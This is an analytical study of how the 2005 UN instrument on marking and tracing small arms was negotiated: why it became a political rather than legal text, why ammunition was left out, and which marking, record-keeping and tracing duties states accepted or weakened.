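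A draft that could become either a legal or a political text also carried a risk for opponents of a legal one. In January, Guillaume advised the Americans to state their position clearly at the outset. According to US Embassy Paris' *French Response to Demarche on Marking and Tracing of SA/LW* (2005), he warned that several countries would otherwise try to force the instrument through as a legal text once it was nearly finished. The Americans had already done so in 2004, and they kept repeating their position.

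### Why the majority gave way

The treaty majority was softer than its public statements suggested, and Washington knew it. Four EU governments, all officially in favour of a treaty, spoke to American diplomats before the second or third session:

| Government | Month (2005) | What its officials said about legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | January | It would not be "catastrophic" if the text were political |
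| Ireland | January | Held to the EU position, but wanted to settle the substance first |
| France | January and June | Not a strong proponent of a treaty; would accept a political text in the end |
| Austria | June | Saw no flexibility in the EU position, but wanted a text the United States could join |

France's position is the most surprising, since France had helped to start the effort in 2000. On 1 June, five days before the final session opened, its officials told the Americans that they would begin by fully backing the EU's demand for a treaty, but that they preferred a political instrument to no agreement. The United States therefore knew that one of the EU's largest members would not insist on a treaty. McDaid and Hack defended the EU line, so the demand was not simply a pretence. But American negotiators had good reason to think that they could refuse a treaty and still get an agreement.

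Because the negotiators decided by consensus, that refusal meant that any agreement could only be a political one. In Vienna the Americans stressed that there had to be a consensus document, and Hack agreed. They also argued that EU delegates must come to New York free to compromise, whatever their common instructions. On legal form this request was one-sided, because the United States had ruled out changing its own position.

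One of the two reasons McDonald gives for the supporters' retreat is their wish to preserve consensus. This may have been partly diplomatic habit, but it also served their interests. They wanted talks on arms brokers and arms transfers too, and would need the large producers to take part. At the UN's regular meeting on the Programme of Action in July 2005, at least 38 states expressed interest in a legally binding instrument on transfers, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. Breaking with the United States over tracing would have made such an instrument harder to achieve. However, McDonald also reports enough frustration with the few opponents that a backlash might have wrecked the tracing talks.

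The suggestion on the last morning of the negotiations that the General Assembly should settle the legal form came too late for delegates to work out the details. Opponents of a treaty also had little reason to agree, because the Assembly decides by majority. McDonald does not explain why the idea went no further. Even if the Assembly had voted for a treaty, it could not have made the United States ratify it.

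McDonald's other reason was that supporters of a treaty would have lost a great deal of substance if the talks had failed. He judged that the text went well beyond existing norms on cooperation in tracing, and that its definition of small arms and light weapons filled a gap left by the Programme of Action. Under the text, a government asked to trace a weapon cannot dispute the requesting government's finding that it is illicit, although it may refuse to answer on certain grounds.

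Guillaume suspected that some campaign groups would have preferred the talks to fail, because they could then push for a separate convention modeled on the mine ban. He offered no evidence, and he clearly disliked the groups' influence on the talks. No government is known to have proposed this in June.

### Sponsorship and the promise of review

By October the opponents of a treaty were promoting the instrument. The United Nations list shows that the United States, Israel and Japan sponsored the draft decision that adopted it, alongside Australia and EU members that had officially wanted a treaty. Egypt is not on the list. The United States sponsored this text even though it voted against much else in that session.

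The United States' sponsorship of the text supports its claim that it objected to a legally binding form and not to tracing itself. A disappointed Caribbean delegate might answer that the United States could sponsor the text because it demanded so little. The list of sponsors does not show which of them is right.

The states that wanted a treaty won one concession on legal form, a promise in paragraph 38 that later review conferences would consider the instrument's "future development". McDonald points out that this could include making some or all of its political commitments legally binding. The paragraph commits states only to considering the matter, but even this went beyond what the United States had wanted in 2001, when it opposed any mandatory review conference, according to the US government's International Information Programs office.

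Supporters of a treaty used the opening almost at once. At the July 2005 meeting, the chairman, Pasi Patokallio of Finland, said that governments widely regretted the instrument's lack of legal force, according to the news agency IPS. Joseph (2006), speaking for the United States, said his government looked forward to "constructive engagement" at the first review conference in June 2006, but the conference ended without an agreed document.

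France, speaking for the EU at a UN meeting in 2008, said the EU would have preferred something more legally binding and broader in scope, but that the existing instrument had its "unreserved support", according to the United Nations. The EU had set aside €299,825 to help states carry out the instrument, mainly through three regional workshops.

The United Nations' *Scattered, Fragmented Weapons-Tracing Data Hinders Effectiveness of Attack on Illicit Small Arms* (2010) reports that some delegates again proposed a legally binding version in 2010. The proposal faced the same obstacle as in 2005, because governments still decided Programme of Action matters by consensus wherever they could.

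## The dispute over ammunition

Besides legal form, the working group's other main dispute was whether governments should mark, record and trace ammunition as well as guns. The United States wanted to keep ammunition out of the instrument and the EU wanted to include it. In the Small Arms Survey chapter, McDonald reports that most other delegations had taken one side or the other and only a handful were flexible. He gives no count, so it is unclear whether including ammunition had as large a majority behind it as a treaty did.

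Guns last for decades, but fighters use up cartridges and have to keep finding more. According to the yearbook Small Arms Survey (2005), ammunition can be harder to obtain than weapons, and soldiers in central Africa once threw working guns into the Ubangi River because they had no ammunition for them. Anders (2005), in *Scope for International Minimum Standards on Tracing Illicit SALW Ammunition*, adds that most illicit ammunition, like most illicit guns, leaks out of the legal market, and that the same traffickers often move both along the same routes. If he is right, an investigator who could trace cartridges would have a second chance of finding the leak when tracing the gun failed.

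### An omission that became an argument

In 1997 the UN's panel of experts on small arms divided its subject into small arms, light weapons, and ammunition and explosives. The last category included cartridges, shells, missiles, hand grenades, landmines and explosives. For the next few years, diplomats could reasonably claim that the term "small arms and light weapons" covered ammunition.

UN negotiators then stopped using the word "ammunition" because of a dispute over explosives, according to the British arms control researcher Owen Greene in his introduction to *Targeting Ammunition* (Pézard and Anders, eds., 2006). A follow-up UN panel met in 1998 and 1999 to review progress. Its members mostly agreed that ammunition belonged with small arms, but they disagreed sharply about explosives. Colombia and Mexico, which were worried about home-made bombs, wanted explosives in the recommendations.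 China, Russia, the United States and several EU members did not. The drafters feared that mentioning ammunition would lead to demands to add explosives, so they mostly wrote "small arms and light weapons" and let each government interpret the phrase as it liked.

A separate group of specialists studied ammunition and explosives at the same time, and the United Nations later printed the two reports in one volume. The specialists concluded that governments knew very little about how ammunition was made, sold, marked and stored. According to Greene, most of their recommendations went unheeded.

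The Programme of Action, adopted in 2001, kept the vague phrase and does not explicitly cover ammunition. IANSA's *The Programme of Action on Small Arms* (2021) attributes the omission to opposition from a few sceptical states, which it does not name. Greene says that most participants thought ammunition was covered anyway. Both accounts could be true, since a few objectors were enough to keep the word out of a text that governments wanted to adopt by consensus.

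The expert group of 2002 and 2003 weakened the supporters' case by calling ammunition part of the problem but giving no guidance on it. Supporters could still point out that the experts had accepted the wide meaning of small arms, but opponents could reply that all the experts' practical recommendations were about weapons and that the General Assembly had based the mandate on those recommendations.

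When the working group met, opponents of including ammunition argued that the group could not negotiate about it because the word "ammunition" did not appear in the mandate. Supporters replied that the mandate's phrase "small arms and light weapons" had included ammunition since 1997.

The supporters were right about the history of the phrase, but an opponent could have used an argument from the dispute over limiting the instrument to military weapons. Delegates who resisted that limit said the 1997 panel had adopted it only because the UN had asked the panel to study weapons in use in particular conflicts. The panel may likewise have included ammunition because of that task, which would not show that a tracing agreement should include it. McDonald does not record anyone making this argument about ammunition.

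The opponents' argument was also weaker than it seemed, because the General Assembly had not excluded ammunition either, and no rule stopped the working group from agreeing on what its own mandate meant. The objection could succeed only because the group made decisions by consensus and some members would not accept the wider reading.

The supporters failed to get ammunition into the adopted instrument's definition. The negotiators copied the 1997 panel's lists of small arms and of light weapons word for word, but left out its list of ammunition and explosives.

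### What marking a cartridge would involve

A gun's frame or receiver lasts as long as the gun does, so the maker can number it, enter the number in a register, and expect the police to be able to read it thirty years later. Factories worldwide make only about one to two million military small arms and light weapons a year, so keeping a separate record for each is manageable.

The Lake City plant in the United States alone makes around 1.2 billion small-calibre cartridges a year for the US Army, according to Greene. That is at least 600 for every military weapon produced worldwide in that time. Each cartridge fires once, which burns the propellant and often deforms the bullet, but the metal case survives. Most automatic weapons eject the case close to the shooter, so it is often the only physical evidence left when the gun is gone.

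Makers commonly stamp a short code on the base of the cartridge case that identifies the factory and often the year. An investigator can use the code to find the factory, but the factory may have sold that year's output to dozens of buyers. A different number on every cartridge would solve this, but it would require billions of numbers a year and a record of where each cartridge went. Greene notes that the requirements, costs and techniques for this differ from those for pistols or rifles.

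Marking cartridges by lot would have been cheaper than giving each one its own number. Factories make cartridges in lots, or batches from a single production run, and normally print the lot number on the packaging. Because ammunition can explode, carriers must treat it as a dangerous good, so it travels with marked packaging and shipping papers that investigators can follow. But a soldier or smuggler soon throws the box away. If the factory also stamped the lot number on each case, the information would stay with the cartridge, and the factory would need one record per lot instead of one per round. Brazil's disarmament statute of December 2003 already required cartridges sold to the police and the armed forces to carry marks identifying the lot and the buyer.

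Researchers were pressing for something similar at the global level. Anders published his case for international minimum standards on 6 June 2005, the day the final session opened. A report written during the talks listed ammunition among the necessary elements of a tracing treaty, according to a summary by NCJRS, a US government library of criminal justice research. The 2006 book called for fuller marking so that investigators could trace rounds fired in war crimes or in countries under arms embargo, and identify the armies and police forces that were losing ammunition from their stores.

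Lot marking would still have given investigators less information than serial numbers do. A lot number identifies a single buyer only if the whole lot went to that buyer or the maker recorded how it was divided. Lot marking also would not have helped trace old stock. People in the Solomon Islands, for example, were still using home-made guns to fire .50-calibre rounds left over from the Second World War. But it would probably have been good enough for one important purpose, finding out which government's stockpile had supplied a war.

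Greene thought that governments could take "easy steps" to improve ammunition marking, while McDonald thought that the expert group's failure to study the subject had made it "exceedingly difficult" to deal with in the talks. They were considering different tasks. A factory can change a stamp fairly easily, but the delegates in New York would have had to agree on which cartridges to mark, how large a lot could be and who would keep the records, without the kind of preparatory work the experts had done for guns. The delegates also disagreed about whether to discuss ammunition at all.

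### The deal of 17 June 2005

Thalmann's package proposal of 16 June included a paragraph on ammunition as a modest compromise. The paragraph, which delegates had first proposed at the second session, was for the preamble, which creates no commitments. It stressed the "close association" between illicit weapons and their ammunition and called for coordination in dealing with both.

The next evening the delegates replaced the paragraph with one that calls for a coordinated and comprehensive approach to "all aspects relating to illicit small arms and light weapons". The deleted paragraph had named ammunition, which was the only word that mattered to its supporters, and a government could have quoted it against anyone who tried to treat cartridges separately from guns. The new paragraph does not name ammunition, so governments can disagree about whether it covers ammunition, depending on whether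 they count ammunition as an aspect of small arms. The delegates ended the dispute much as the drafters had in 1999, with a phrase that each side could read in its own way.

McDonald still sees some value in the new paragraph. He thinks states can cite it when they want a future negotiating mandate to include everything they consider essential, including ammunition. That is possible, though he also says the paragraph's force is limited because it is in the preamble.

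Supporters got something more definite outside the instrument, when the working group's report to the General Assembly recommended that the UN address ammunition comprehensively "as part of a separate process". The group named no forum, set no date and did not specify that the process should deal with marking or tracing. In late 2005 McDonald could not tell what would come of the recommendation.

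McDonald also feared that governments would keep guns and ammunition separate in later negotiations simply because they had done so in this one. Supporters of including ammunition had argued all along that the two belonged together, but they had now accepted a recommendation to treat them separately. There is a technical reason to separate them for marking, but not for controls on arms brokers or international transfers, since a broker can sell both in one deal.

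### What the existing treaties required

When the instrument reached the First Committee in October 2005, Uruguay abstained, partly because of the instrument's legal form. Its delegate also complained that the text did not contain "a single reference to ammunition". Speaking for MERCOSUR and its partners, he called ammunition "an essential component" of small arms and said that the omission put the Programme of Action "in direct contradiction" with recent international law, according to the United Nations record. He cited the Firearms Protocol and the inter-American firearms convention, which both have "ammunition" in their titles. Jamaica and the Caribbean Community also said that the text should have included ammunition.

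Uruguay was right that both treaties cover ammunition, but neither requires states to have it marked. The Protocol, which UNODA's *Small Arms 2008* (2008) prints alongside the tracing instrument, and the convention compare with the instrument as follows:

| | Firearms Protocol (2001) | Inter-American convention (1997) | Tracing instrument (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | Firearms only | Firearms only | Small arms and light weapons only |
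| Records | Firearms for at least ten years; ammunition "where appropriate and feasible" | Firearms only, for a "reasonable time" | Weapons only |
| Help with tracing | Firearms, parts and ammunition | Firearms, ammunition and explosives | Weapons only |
| Export and import licences | Include ammunition | Include ammunition | Outside its scope |

Both treaties also require states to criminalize the illicit manufacturing and trafficking of ammunition. They commit governments to help one another trace cartridges but do not require anyone to put a traceable mark on them, so tracing a spent case depends on whatever the maker chose to stamp on it. The Protocol also excludes many transfers between governments, even though military stocks are one of the main sources of diverted ammunition.

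"Direct contradiction" was too strong, since nothing in the instrument stops a state from carrying out its treaty duties on ammunition. The delegate had a better point about the trend. Governments had agreed twice, in 1997 and 2001, to trace ammunition as far as they could, but in 2005 they adopted a worldwide tracing agreement that left ammunition out.

The treaties are also evidence of what was possible in June 2005. The working group could have copied the Protocol's sentence on helping to trace ammunition without requiring any new marks, so the technical difficulty of marking cartridges does not explain why it didn't. Copying the sentence would have helped investigators little, but it would have kept ammunition in the instrument and given supporters something to build on at later reviews.

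### How well the evidence supports each explanation

The best-documented explanation is the procedural one, that ammunition lay outside the mandate. McDonald reports that opponents made this argument, and the word "ammunition" does not appear in the resolution. The documents cannot show how many delegations actually objected for this reason. A government that opposed tracing cartridges for other reasons had an incentive to cite the mandate to avoid debating the idea's merits.

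The evidence that technical difficulty kept ammunition out of the instrument is mixed. Cartridges are harder to mark than guns, and the lack of preparatory work hurt. But McDonald does not list technical difficulty among the opponents' arguments, and the Brazilian law and the Protocol's weaker wording were both available as models. The difficulty probably made it easier for supporters to give way, since they could see how much work remained, but it is less likely to be why the opponents refused.

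The remaining explanation is political. In January 2005, American diplomats had told other governments that including ammunition was a "red line". Under the consensus rule, the United States could keep ammunition out for as long as it held that position. This was not a general refusal to link ammunition to small arms, since the United States had signed the inter-American convention, which covers both, in 1997. But it had signed under an earlier administration and had not ratified the convention.

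The American motive is harder to establish. In autumn 2005 France proposed a UN resolution on surplus ammunition stockpiles, partly because the instrument excluded ammunition. Widmer and Buchanan's *Small arms control* reports that the United States objected because the text might seem to refer to stocks not held by states, and that the wording changed to meet the objection. It also says that the Programme of Action leaves out civilian gun ownership because the United States insisted on the omission. Together these suggest that American officials wanted to keep the UN away from privately owned guns and ammunition. This fits the French official's remark about American lobbies against registration, but it is an inference from other negotiations.

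Military secrecy is another possible motive, which other governments could share. Greene describes ammunition as more secret than weapons, because anyone who knows an army's stocks can estimate how long it could fight. Tracing records would show who had bought what, though not total stocks, and a government whose cartridges kept turning up in an embargoed country might want to keep those records secret too. Greene was writing about ammunition in general and does not say that any delegation in New York raised the point.

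GRIP (2008), the Brussels research group, believed that better marking and records could make ammunition traceable. It thought the missing element was the political will to change national laws, and found enthusiasm for this "noticeably lacking" at the top of governments. GRIP had campaigned for ammunition tracing for years and was hardly neutral, but its view fits what happened in June 2005. The delegates could have included a weak provision on ammunition without solving any of the technical problems, but the governments that objected would not accept even a sentence in the preamble.

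## What states agreed to do for each weapon, and where they weakened it

With ammunition excluded, the delegates had only the weapons themselves to regulate. Most of the duties they discussed were unit-level obligations, which apply to each individual item, such as marking a rifle, keeping a record of it, and answering foreign police who ask about it. Governments readily accepted some of these duties, weakened others and refused a few.

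No source ranks the duties by how strongly governments resisted them, and the published accounts rarely name the objectors. But the delegates worked from two earlier texts, and comparing these with the final wording shows where governments went further than before and where they held back. The first is the United Nations' *Protocol against the Illicit Manufacturing of and Trafficking in Firearms* (2001), known as the Firearms Protocol, which binds only the states that join it. The second is the expert group's 2003 report, which was not binding.

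| Duty | Firearms Protocol (2001) | Expert group (2003) | Tracing instrument (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique mark at manufacture | Required | Recommended for all weapons | Required |
| Mark at import | Required, except for temporary imports | Only "if necessary" | "To the extent possible" |
| Keeping records | At least 10 years | "As long as needed for the purposes of tracing", as each state judges | At least 30 years for manufacturing records and 20 for others |
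| Answering tracing requests | Promptly, "within available means" | Detailed minimum standards | Promptly, with listed grounds for refusal |

### The duties that states accepted

In the Small Arms Survey chapter, McDonald reports that delegates had no serious dispute over marking guns at manufacture. They took most of the wording from the Protocol. Countries that already mark their guns with symbols and codes may keep doing so. Marks must be durable, on an exposed surface, and readable without tools.

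Producers had little reason to object, because they already did most of this. According to the yearbook Small Arms Survey (2009), weapons in war zones rarely lack serial numbers, and those that do have usually lost them through wear. The delegates encouraged but did not require some other marks that would help an investigator, such as the model and year of manufacture. Factories tend to number and file their weapons by model, so a clerk who has only a serial number may face a very long search. The delegates also allowed symbols, which can make a weapon harder to identify. The yearbook reproduces factory marks that only a specialist could recognise, and concludes that many states do not meet the instrument's rule.

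Governments moved furthest on records. Many delegations argued that states should keep them indefinitely, or at least for much longer than the Protocol's ten years, because a well-kept gun works for several decades. American embassy cables show that others thought 30 years was unrealistic. The delegates agreed that states would keep all records indefinitely "to the extent possible", and in any case keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records for at least 20. They also agreed that factories and dealers that go out of business must hand their records to the state.

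Governments tripled the period for keeping manufacturing records, although McDonald describes record-keeping as a subject that many of them approached with caution. Some had constitutional limits on what they could record, and the subject touches on civilian gun ownership, which governments regard as their own business. They accepted the longer period partly because, under the instrument, the choice of record-keeping methods "is a national prerogative", so each government decides for itself. One country can run a central computer register, and another can leave paper ledgers with its gun dealers or its provinces.

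The phrase comes up again in the part on tracing, where the choice of tracing systems "will remain a national prerogative". The delegates also let each state choose its marking method, such as stamping, engraving or laser etching. In each case they required a result. A state may keep its records however it likes, but it "will ensure" that they are accurate and comprehensive enough for a timely trace. This was a sensible compromise for governments that wanted to trace guns without reorganizing one another's bureaucracies. Its weakness is that nobody outside the country can check the records, so other governments learn of a bad system only when a trace fails.

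States also agreed to report every two years on how they were carrying out the instrument. This went further than the Programme of Action, under which reporting was voluntary, but the requirement was weak. Each government writes its own report, can include it in its report on the Programme, and has to describe its experience with traces only "where appropriate".

The delegates again went beyond the Protocol on confiscated weapons. The Protocol says that states should destroy illicit guns they seize unless they have authorised another use and marked the guns. The instrument requires states to either destroy each gun or give it a unique mark and record it, and to store it securely until they have done so. The police already hold these guns, and there are usually few enough to handle one by one.

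### Import marking

An import mark is a second mark added when a weapon enters a country, naming that country and, if possible, the year. The Protocol makes it compulsory. The expert group had made it close to optional, and the working group argued for a long time over which to follow. Belgium's compromise, settled on the last evening, refers to the Protocol's rule and then calls on states to require import marks "to the extent possible". A weapon that arrives without a serial number should also be given one.

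McDonald reports that many countries, worried about the cost, were at first unwilling to accept even this much. The Small Arms Survey summary of his chapter nonetheless calls the failure to make import marks mandatory "a crucial weakness". Both judgements are fair, because the reluctant states gave some ground but a state can still do nothing and say that marking was not possible. The United Kingdom, for example, stated in *International Transfers* (2016), part of its report to the UN, that it did not require import marks, though importers and exporters had to keep records.

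Opponents of import marks also argued that a gun sold several times would run out of room for them, and that stamping a rare or expensive firearm would deface it. According to the 2009 Small Arms Survey yearbook, countries that mark imports have found ways around each objection. For example, American regulators can let the owner of a valuable gun put the mark under the grip or stock, in return for keeping extra records.

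The physical difficulties are more serious. According to the Small Arms Survey, officials at a 2011 UN expert meeting explained that stamping a finished gun hard enough to leave a lasting mark can damage it or void the maker's warranty. Laser engraving does no harm but is easier to remove. Many newer handguns have polymer frames, which hold a mark poorly. A buyer can avoid these problems by asking the factory to add the import mark during production, as Brazil, Lebanon and Venezuela have done. This works for direct orders but not for guns that a dealer bought years earlier, and a factory can refuse because of the expense.

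Adding a few characters is cheap for a factory, which already has marking equipment, but an importing country has to buy machines, train staff and handle every weapon that arrives. Much of the benefit goes to other countries, since the mark is useful only if the gun goes missing, and the gun may then turn up abroad. A government that counts only its own costs and benefits will therefore mark fewer guns than its neighbours would like. McDonald does not name the governments that complained, so it is unclear whether some of them also wanted a treaty.

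Foreign aid could have changed this calculation. Many developing countries said they would need help to carry out the instrument and asked for strong language on assistance. They got only a promise that states able to help "will, upon request, seriously consider" doing so. Governments that might have had to pay for other countries' marking machines were as careful about cost as the importers were.

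### A rifle that passes through four countries

Much depends on the import mark. Suppose a factory in country A makes a rifle in 2006 and sells it to the army of country B that year. In 2008, B resells it to a dealer in country C. Someone later steals it from the dealer, and in 2024 police in country D seize it from a smuggler. Nobody has added an import mark, so the police can read only the factory's marks.

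| Country | Records it should hold | How D finds out that it should ask |
|---|---|---|
| A | The factory's record of the rifle and its first buyer; export papers naming B | From the factory's mark |
| B | Import papers; the army's inventory; export papers naming C | From A's answer |
| C | Import papers; the dealer's stock records, which should show the loss | From B's answer |
| D | A record of the seizure | |

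The records that would solve the case are in C, but the police in D do not know that C was involved. They have to ask A, which can direct them to B, and then rely on B to tell them about C. B's army may have lost the inventory, or B's export papers may not identify individual guns. A licence under the United Nations Protocol, for instance, only has to give a description and the quantity of the firearms, so B also needs a list that ties serial numbers to the shipment. B may also be unwilling to discuss army weapons.

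If B cannot or will not answer, the trace stops there. The police know that B's army once lawfully held the rifle and may wrongly suspect that the army leaked it. Officials at the 2011 meeting described incomplete traces as a common problem. They said that even where a manufacturer still had its original record, there was a high risk of a gap in the records after the first sale, and that older weapons without import marks were often untraceable.

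If C had marked the rifle in 2008, the police could read the mark and ask C directly. They would not need an answer from A or B, so it would not matter whether B had kept its records. If only B had marked the rifle, the police could skip A but would still need B to tell them about C. The last lawful importer's mark is therefore the most useful. Since no importer can know whether it will be the last, each has to mark the rifle.

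The instrument's longer record-keeping periods make up for some of this. Under the Protocol's ten-year minimum, A could have thrown away its records in 2016 and B its export papers in 2018, years before the seizure. Under the instrument, B should keep those papers until 2028. Keeping records longer preserves more of the chain, but one careless government can still lose its part, whereas a mark stays on the gun.

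Tracing can work well without import marks when the chain is short. In 2003, a UN panel of experts found many new Serbian assault rifles in the hands of both sides in Liberia's civil war and sent some of the serial numbers to the Serbian defence ministry. The ministry matched them to rifles made in 2001 and 2002 that a Belgrade company, Temex, had declared as a shipment to Nigeria. According to the Small Arms Survey yearbook, the shipment had travelled on a forged certificate and gone straight to the forces of Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, in breach of a UN arms embargo. Serbia then revoked the company's licences. Because the rifles were almost new and had gone straight to Liberia, investigators needed an answer from only one government.

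### State stocks, parts and the right to refuse

Armies and police forces hold many old weapons, and theft and corrupt sales from their stores are a major source of illicit guns. Many of these weapons lack adequate marks, so no one can trace them once they leave the store. The instrument requires only that weapons government forces hold "for their own use" be "duly marked", and the rules on the content of factory marks "do not necessarily" apply to them. McDonald calls this standard relatively low and sees a possible loophole for weapons that government forces hold for other purposes, which might include surplus guns waiting for a buyer.

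Still, the delegates rejected a broader exemption, which some wanted to copy from the clause that removes many government transfers from the Protocol. After a hard argument, they chose a paragraph confirming that states may still acquire, make, transfer and keep small arms for their defence and security. This changes little, since nobody had suggested otherwise. Governments accepted that the instrument would apply to military weapons, on which the Protocol is weak, but they committed to little on the stocks they already had.

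The delegates agreed that a unique mark "should" go on one essential or structural component whose destruction would make the weapon permanently useless. On most guns this is the frame or receiver, the main body that holds the other parts together. The delegates only encouraged marks on other parts, such as the barrel, slide or cylinder.

According to the Small Arms Survey account of the 2011 meeting, this rule came from the expert group's warning that traffickers could assemble an unmarked gun from unmarked parts. The instrument goes further than the Protocol here, because the Protocol has no rule on where the mark goes. But because only one part must be marked, police who find a crate of loose barrels and slides may have nothing to trace. The instrument's tracing duties also cover only whole weapons, whereas parties to the Protocol must help trace parts too.

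There is a practical reason to require a mark on only one part. Owners replace barrels and slides, and some newer guns are designed so that major components can be swapped routinely. If a gun's parts carry different serial numbers, an investigator may trace the wrong one. McDonald records no argument over this paragraph, so the limit may have had more to do with convenience than with resistance to marking more parts. It does show that delegates were content to identify a weapon by a single part.

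Governments took more care over what they would have to tell one another. A state that receives a tracing request must acknowledge it within a reasonable time and supply all available information relevant to the trace. The word "relevant" was a response to many delegations' fear that other states would use requests for political ends. The reply can then fall short on any of these grounds:

- it would compromise a criminal investigation that is still under way;
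- it would violate laws that protect confidential information;
- the requesting state cannot guarantee that it will keep the answer confidential;
- there are reasons of national security consistent with the UN Charter.

These exceptions were in the drafts from the start. Campaigners objected to the national security exception, but it had broad support, presumably including from governments that wanted a treaty. The delegates did narrow one exception, which in an earlier draft would have let a state refuse whenever a reply breached "domestic law" of any kind.

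A state that delays, limits or refuses an answer must give its reasons, and the other state can ask for clarification. McDonald thinks the exceptions give "broad cover" to a government determined to avoid its commitment, but that the duty to explain will make bad faith easier to spot. He is probably right on both points, though only the requesting state sees the explanation, and a government that cites national security need not reveal much. In the rifle example, B could cite national security and tell the police in D nothing about its army's sales.

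The instrument is much more detailed than the Protocol, whose duty to answer tracing requests is a single general clause. That detail partly explains the instrument's list of exceptions, because states that had agreed to a procedure with required contents also wanted to write down when they could depart from it.

### The proposals that failed

At the first session, every state that spoke on the subject wanted existing organisations to support the instrument, and there was virtually no support for a new one, even a small clearing house to pass information between governments. The UN Secretariat circulates the names of national contact points and details of each country's marks. Interpol, the international police organisation, can help with a trace if a state asks.

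No majority was pressing for a central body, as one had been for a treaty. Avoiding one saved money and left each government in control of its own files, but it also meant that nobody would hold a register of weapons across borders. With a central register, the police in D could have learned at once that the rifle had gone to C, whether or not C had marked it, but only if A, B and C had all reported every sale.

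Delegates fought over whether UN peacekeeping missions should be able to request traces. Some wanted this because countries at war often lack working police forces and intact records, and a failed state may have no authority able to make a request. The Small Arms Survey yearbook argues that in such cases peacekeepers and UN sanctions investigators are best placed to trace weapons.

The group eventually removed peacekeeping operations and other non-state bodies from the rules on who may request a trace, so states agreed to answer requests only from other states. A government may still help a peacekeeping mission voluntarily, and the Security Council can order governments to do so. Serbia's help to a UN panel on Liberia shows that voluntary cooperation can work, but the panel's request would not have counted as a tracing request under the instrument. In 2006 and 2007, governments answered only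 about 30 per cent of requests from UN sanctions panels. It is impossible to tell how many more they would have answered if the instrument had covered such requests.

The failure to agree on optional annexes is the strangest, since they would have imposed no obligations. They would have included standard forms for tracing requests and replies. Their absence was a small practical loss, which Interpol partly repaired when it introduced its own standard form in 2009. At the 2011 meeting, officials named requests with too little information as a main cause of failed traces.

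### What the resisted duties had in common

Governments most resisted duties that imposed costs on importing countries, exposed the state's own weapons, or took away its control over information. The concern about costs is clearest in the resistance to import marking, and the concern about state weapons is reflected in the lenient rule for army stocks. The grounds for refusing to share information and the exclusion of peacekeepers both reflect governments' wish to decide for themselves who would learn what. Governments more readily accepted marking at manufacture, which cost producers little, and longer record-keeping periods, which left the records in their own countries.

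Import marking may have raised the other two concerns as well. A factory's mark shows who made a gun, which is rarely embarrassing, but an import mark shows anyone who picks up the gun which country last held it lawfully. That country can refuse to answer a tracing request, but it cannot withhold what the mark shows. A government whose army was losing rifles might have preferred not to mark them. This is a guess, since no delegate is on record as making this argument and cost is the only objection that McDonald reports from the talks.

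The pattern has exceptions. States accepted the longer record periods even though these imposed costs on factories and dealers as well as on governments. Governments may have found the duty easier to accept because the hardest part, keeping a file into its third decade, lay far in the future. The annexes failed although they were free and voluntary, because some states would not include them until the whole group had agreed on their contents. Softer wording also may not always reflect stronger resistance. The sources record a long argument over import marking and its cause. For parts and army stocks, they give the outcome but contain little about how delegates reached it, so the place of these two in any ranking is less certain.

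## Whether the political form changed what states did

Supporters of a treaty predicted in 2005 that many governments would neglect a text with no legal force. Opponents predicted that a political text would cover more countries than a treaty and take effect sooner. More than twenty years later, the evidence only partly settles the dispute. Most of it comes from governments' reports about themselves, and nobody can observe how the same governments would have behaved under a tracing treaty. The closest comparisons are with two treaties that partly overlap with the instrument, the Firearms Protocol and the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013.

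### Obligation, precision and delegation

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), treat the difference between binding and non-binding agreements as a matter of degree. They rate agreements on three scales. Obligation is how firmly the text binds its members in law. Precision is how exactly it sets out what they must do. Delegation is how much authority they give to a third party, such as a court or secretariat, to interpret the rules, check performance or settle disputes. Hard law rates high on all three, and an agreement becomes softer as any of them drops.

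| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing instrument | None in law, but applies to every UN member | High on records and tracing requests; low on import marks, army stocks and aid | Almost none |
| Firearms Protocol | Legal, for about 120 parties | High on import marks; low on tracing | Low: peer review, and a dispute clause that parties may opt out of |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Legal, for 118 parties | Annual reports with a fixed deadline; vaguer on when to refuse an export; no duty to mark weapons | Low: a small secretariat, a yearly conference, and arbitration only if both sides agree |

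The instrument is more precise than either treaty on tracing requests, but vague on the duties that governments disliked most. It delegates almost no authority, because Interpol and the UN secretariat help only when states ask, and no outside body can rule that a government refused a trace without good reason.

The treaty supporters' argument that only a legal text was enforceable confused obligation with delegation. Delegates from both camps had rejected even a small clearing house, so a tracing treaty would probably have rated about as low on delegation as the instrument does.

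Abbott and Snidal also argue that governments often have good reasons to choose softer agreements, which are quicker to negotiate and let them keep more control over their own affairs. Governments can start with a soft agreement and harden it later. In 2005, supporters of a treaty accepted a political text partly in return for the promise of a later review, which offered a chance to harden it.

### Preparations in 2005

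In the autumn of 2005, the Small Arms Survey and three collaborators asked officials in 37 countries in the Americas, Europe and southern Africa how they were preparing for the instrument. Thirty replied. The seven that did not included the United States, Italy, Spain and the Czech Republic, all of which make guns. Some officials simply said that their countries complied. Others said they had not yet checked, and only a handful said they would have to change a law or a practice. Many governments had not decided who would serve as the national contact point for tracing.

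The replies from southern Africa are the most useful for judging whether legal form mattered. Governments there already had a binding regional firearms protocol, in force since November 2004. Officials said they were committed to both the regional protocol and the tracing instrument, but several countries reviewed their gun laws on the regional protocol's timetable and expected to consider the instrument only in some later general review. In one or two other countries, officials seemed to assume that carrying out the Firearms Protocol would also satisfy the instrument, although the two differ on several points.

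This is roughly what supporters of a treaty had predicted. Ministries with two sets of duties dealt with the binding ones first. But the regional protocol's legal force may not have been the only reason it came first. Governments had adopted it in 2001, four years before the tracing instrument, and its members were setting up their own arrangements for sharing information. The researchers also asked their questions before the instrument applied to anyone, so the answers are about intentions.

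### Tracing requests and records

At a meeting of experts from UN member states in New York from 9 to 13 May 2011, some reported a fairly high success rate in tracing, but others said that some of their requests had received no reply. The Small Arms Survey notes in its account of the meeting that failing to reply breaches the instrument. Late replies also caused problems, because police could have to release a suspect for lack of evidence when the legal limit on detention ran out.

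States' record-keeping had similar gaps. Several governments kept records for the 20 or 30 years the instrument sets, and many kept them indefinitely, but one cited ten years, the figure in the Firearms Protocol. Another destroyed its record one year after disposing of a weapon. A delegate objected that this could help a thief, because a gun that had been sold instead of destroyed would then be untraceable. Several states had not yet named a contact point or had been slow to name one, partly because ministries disagreed about which of them should do it.

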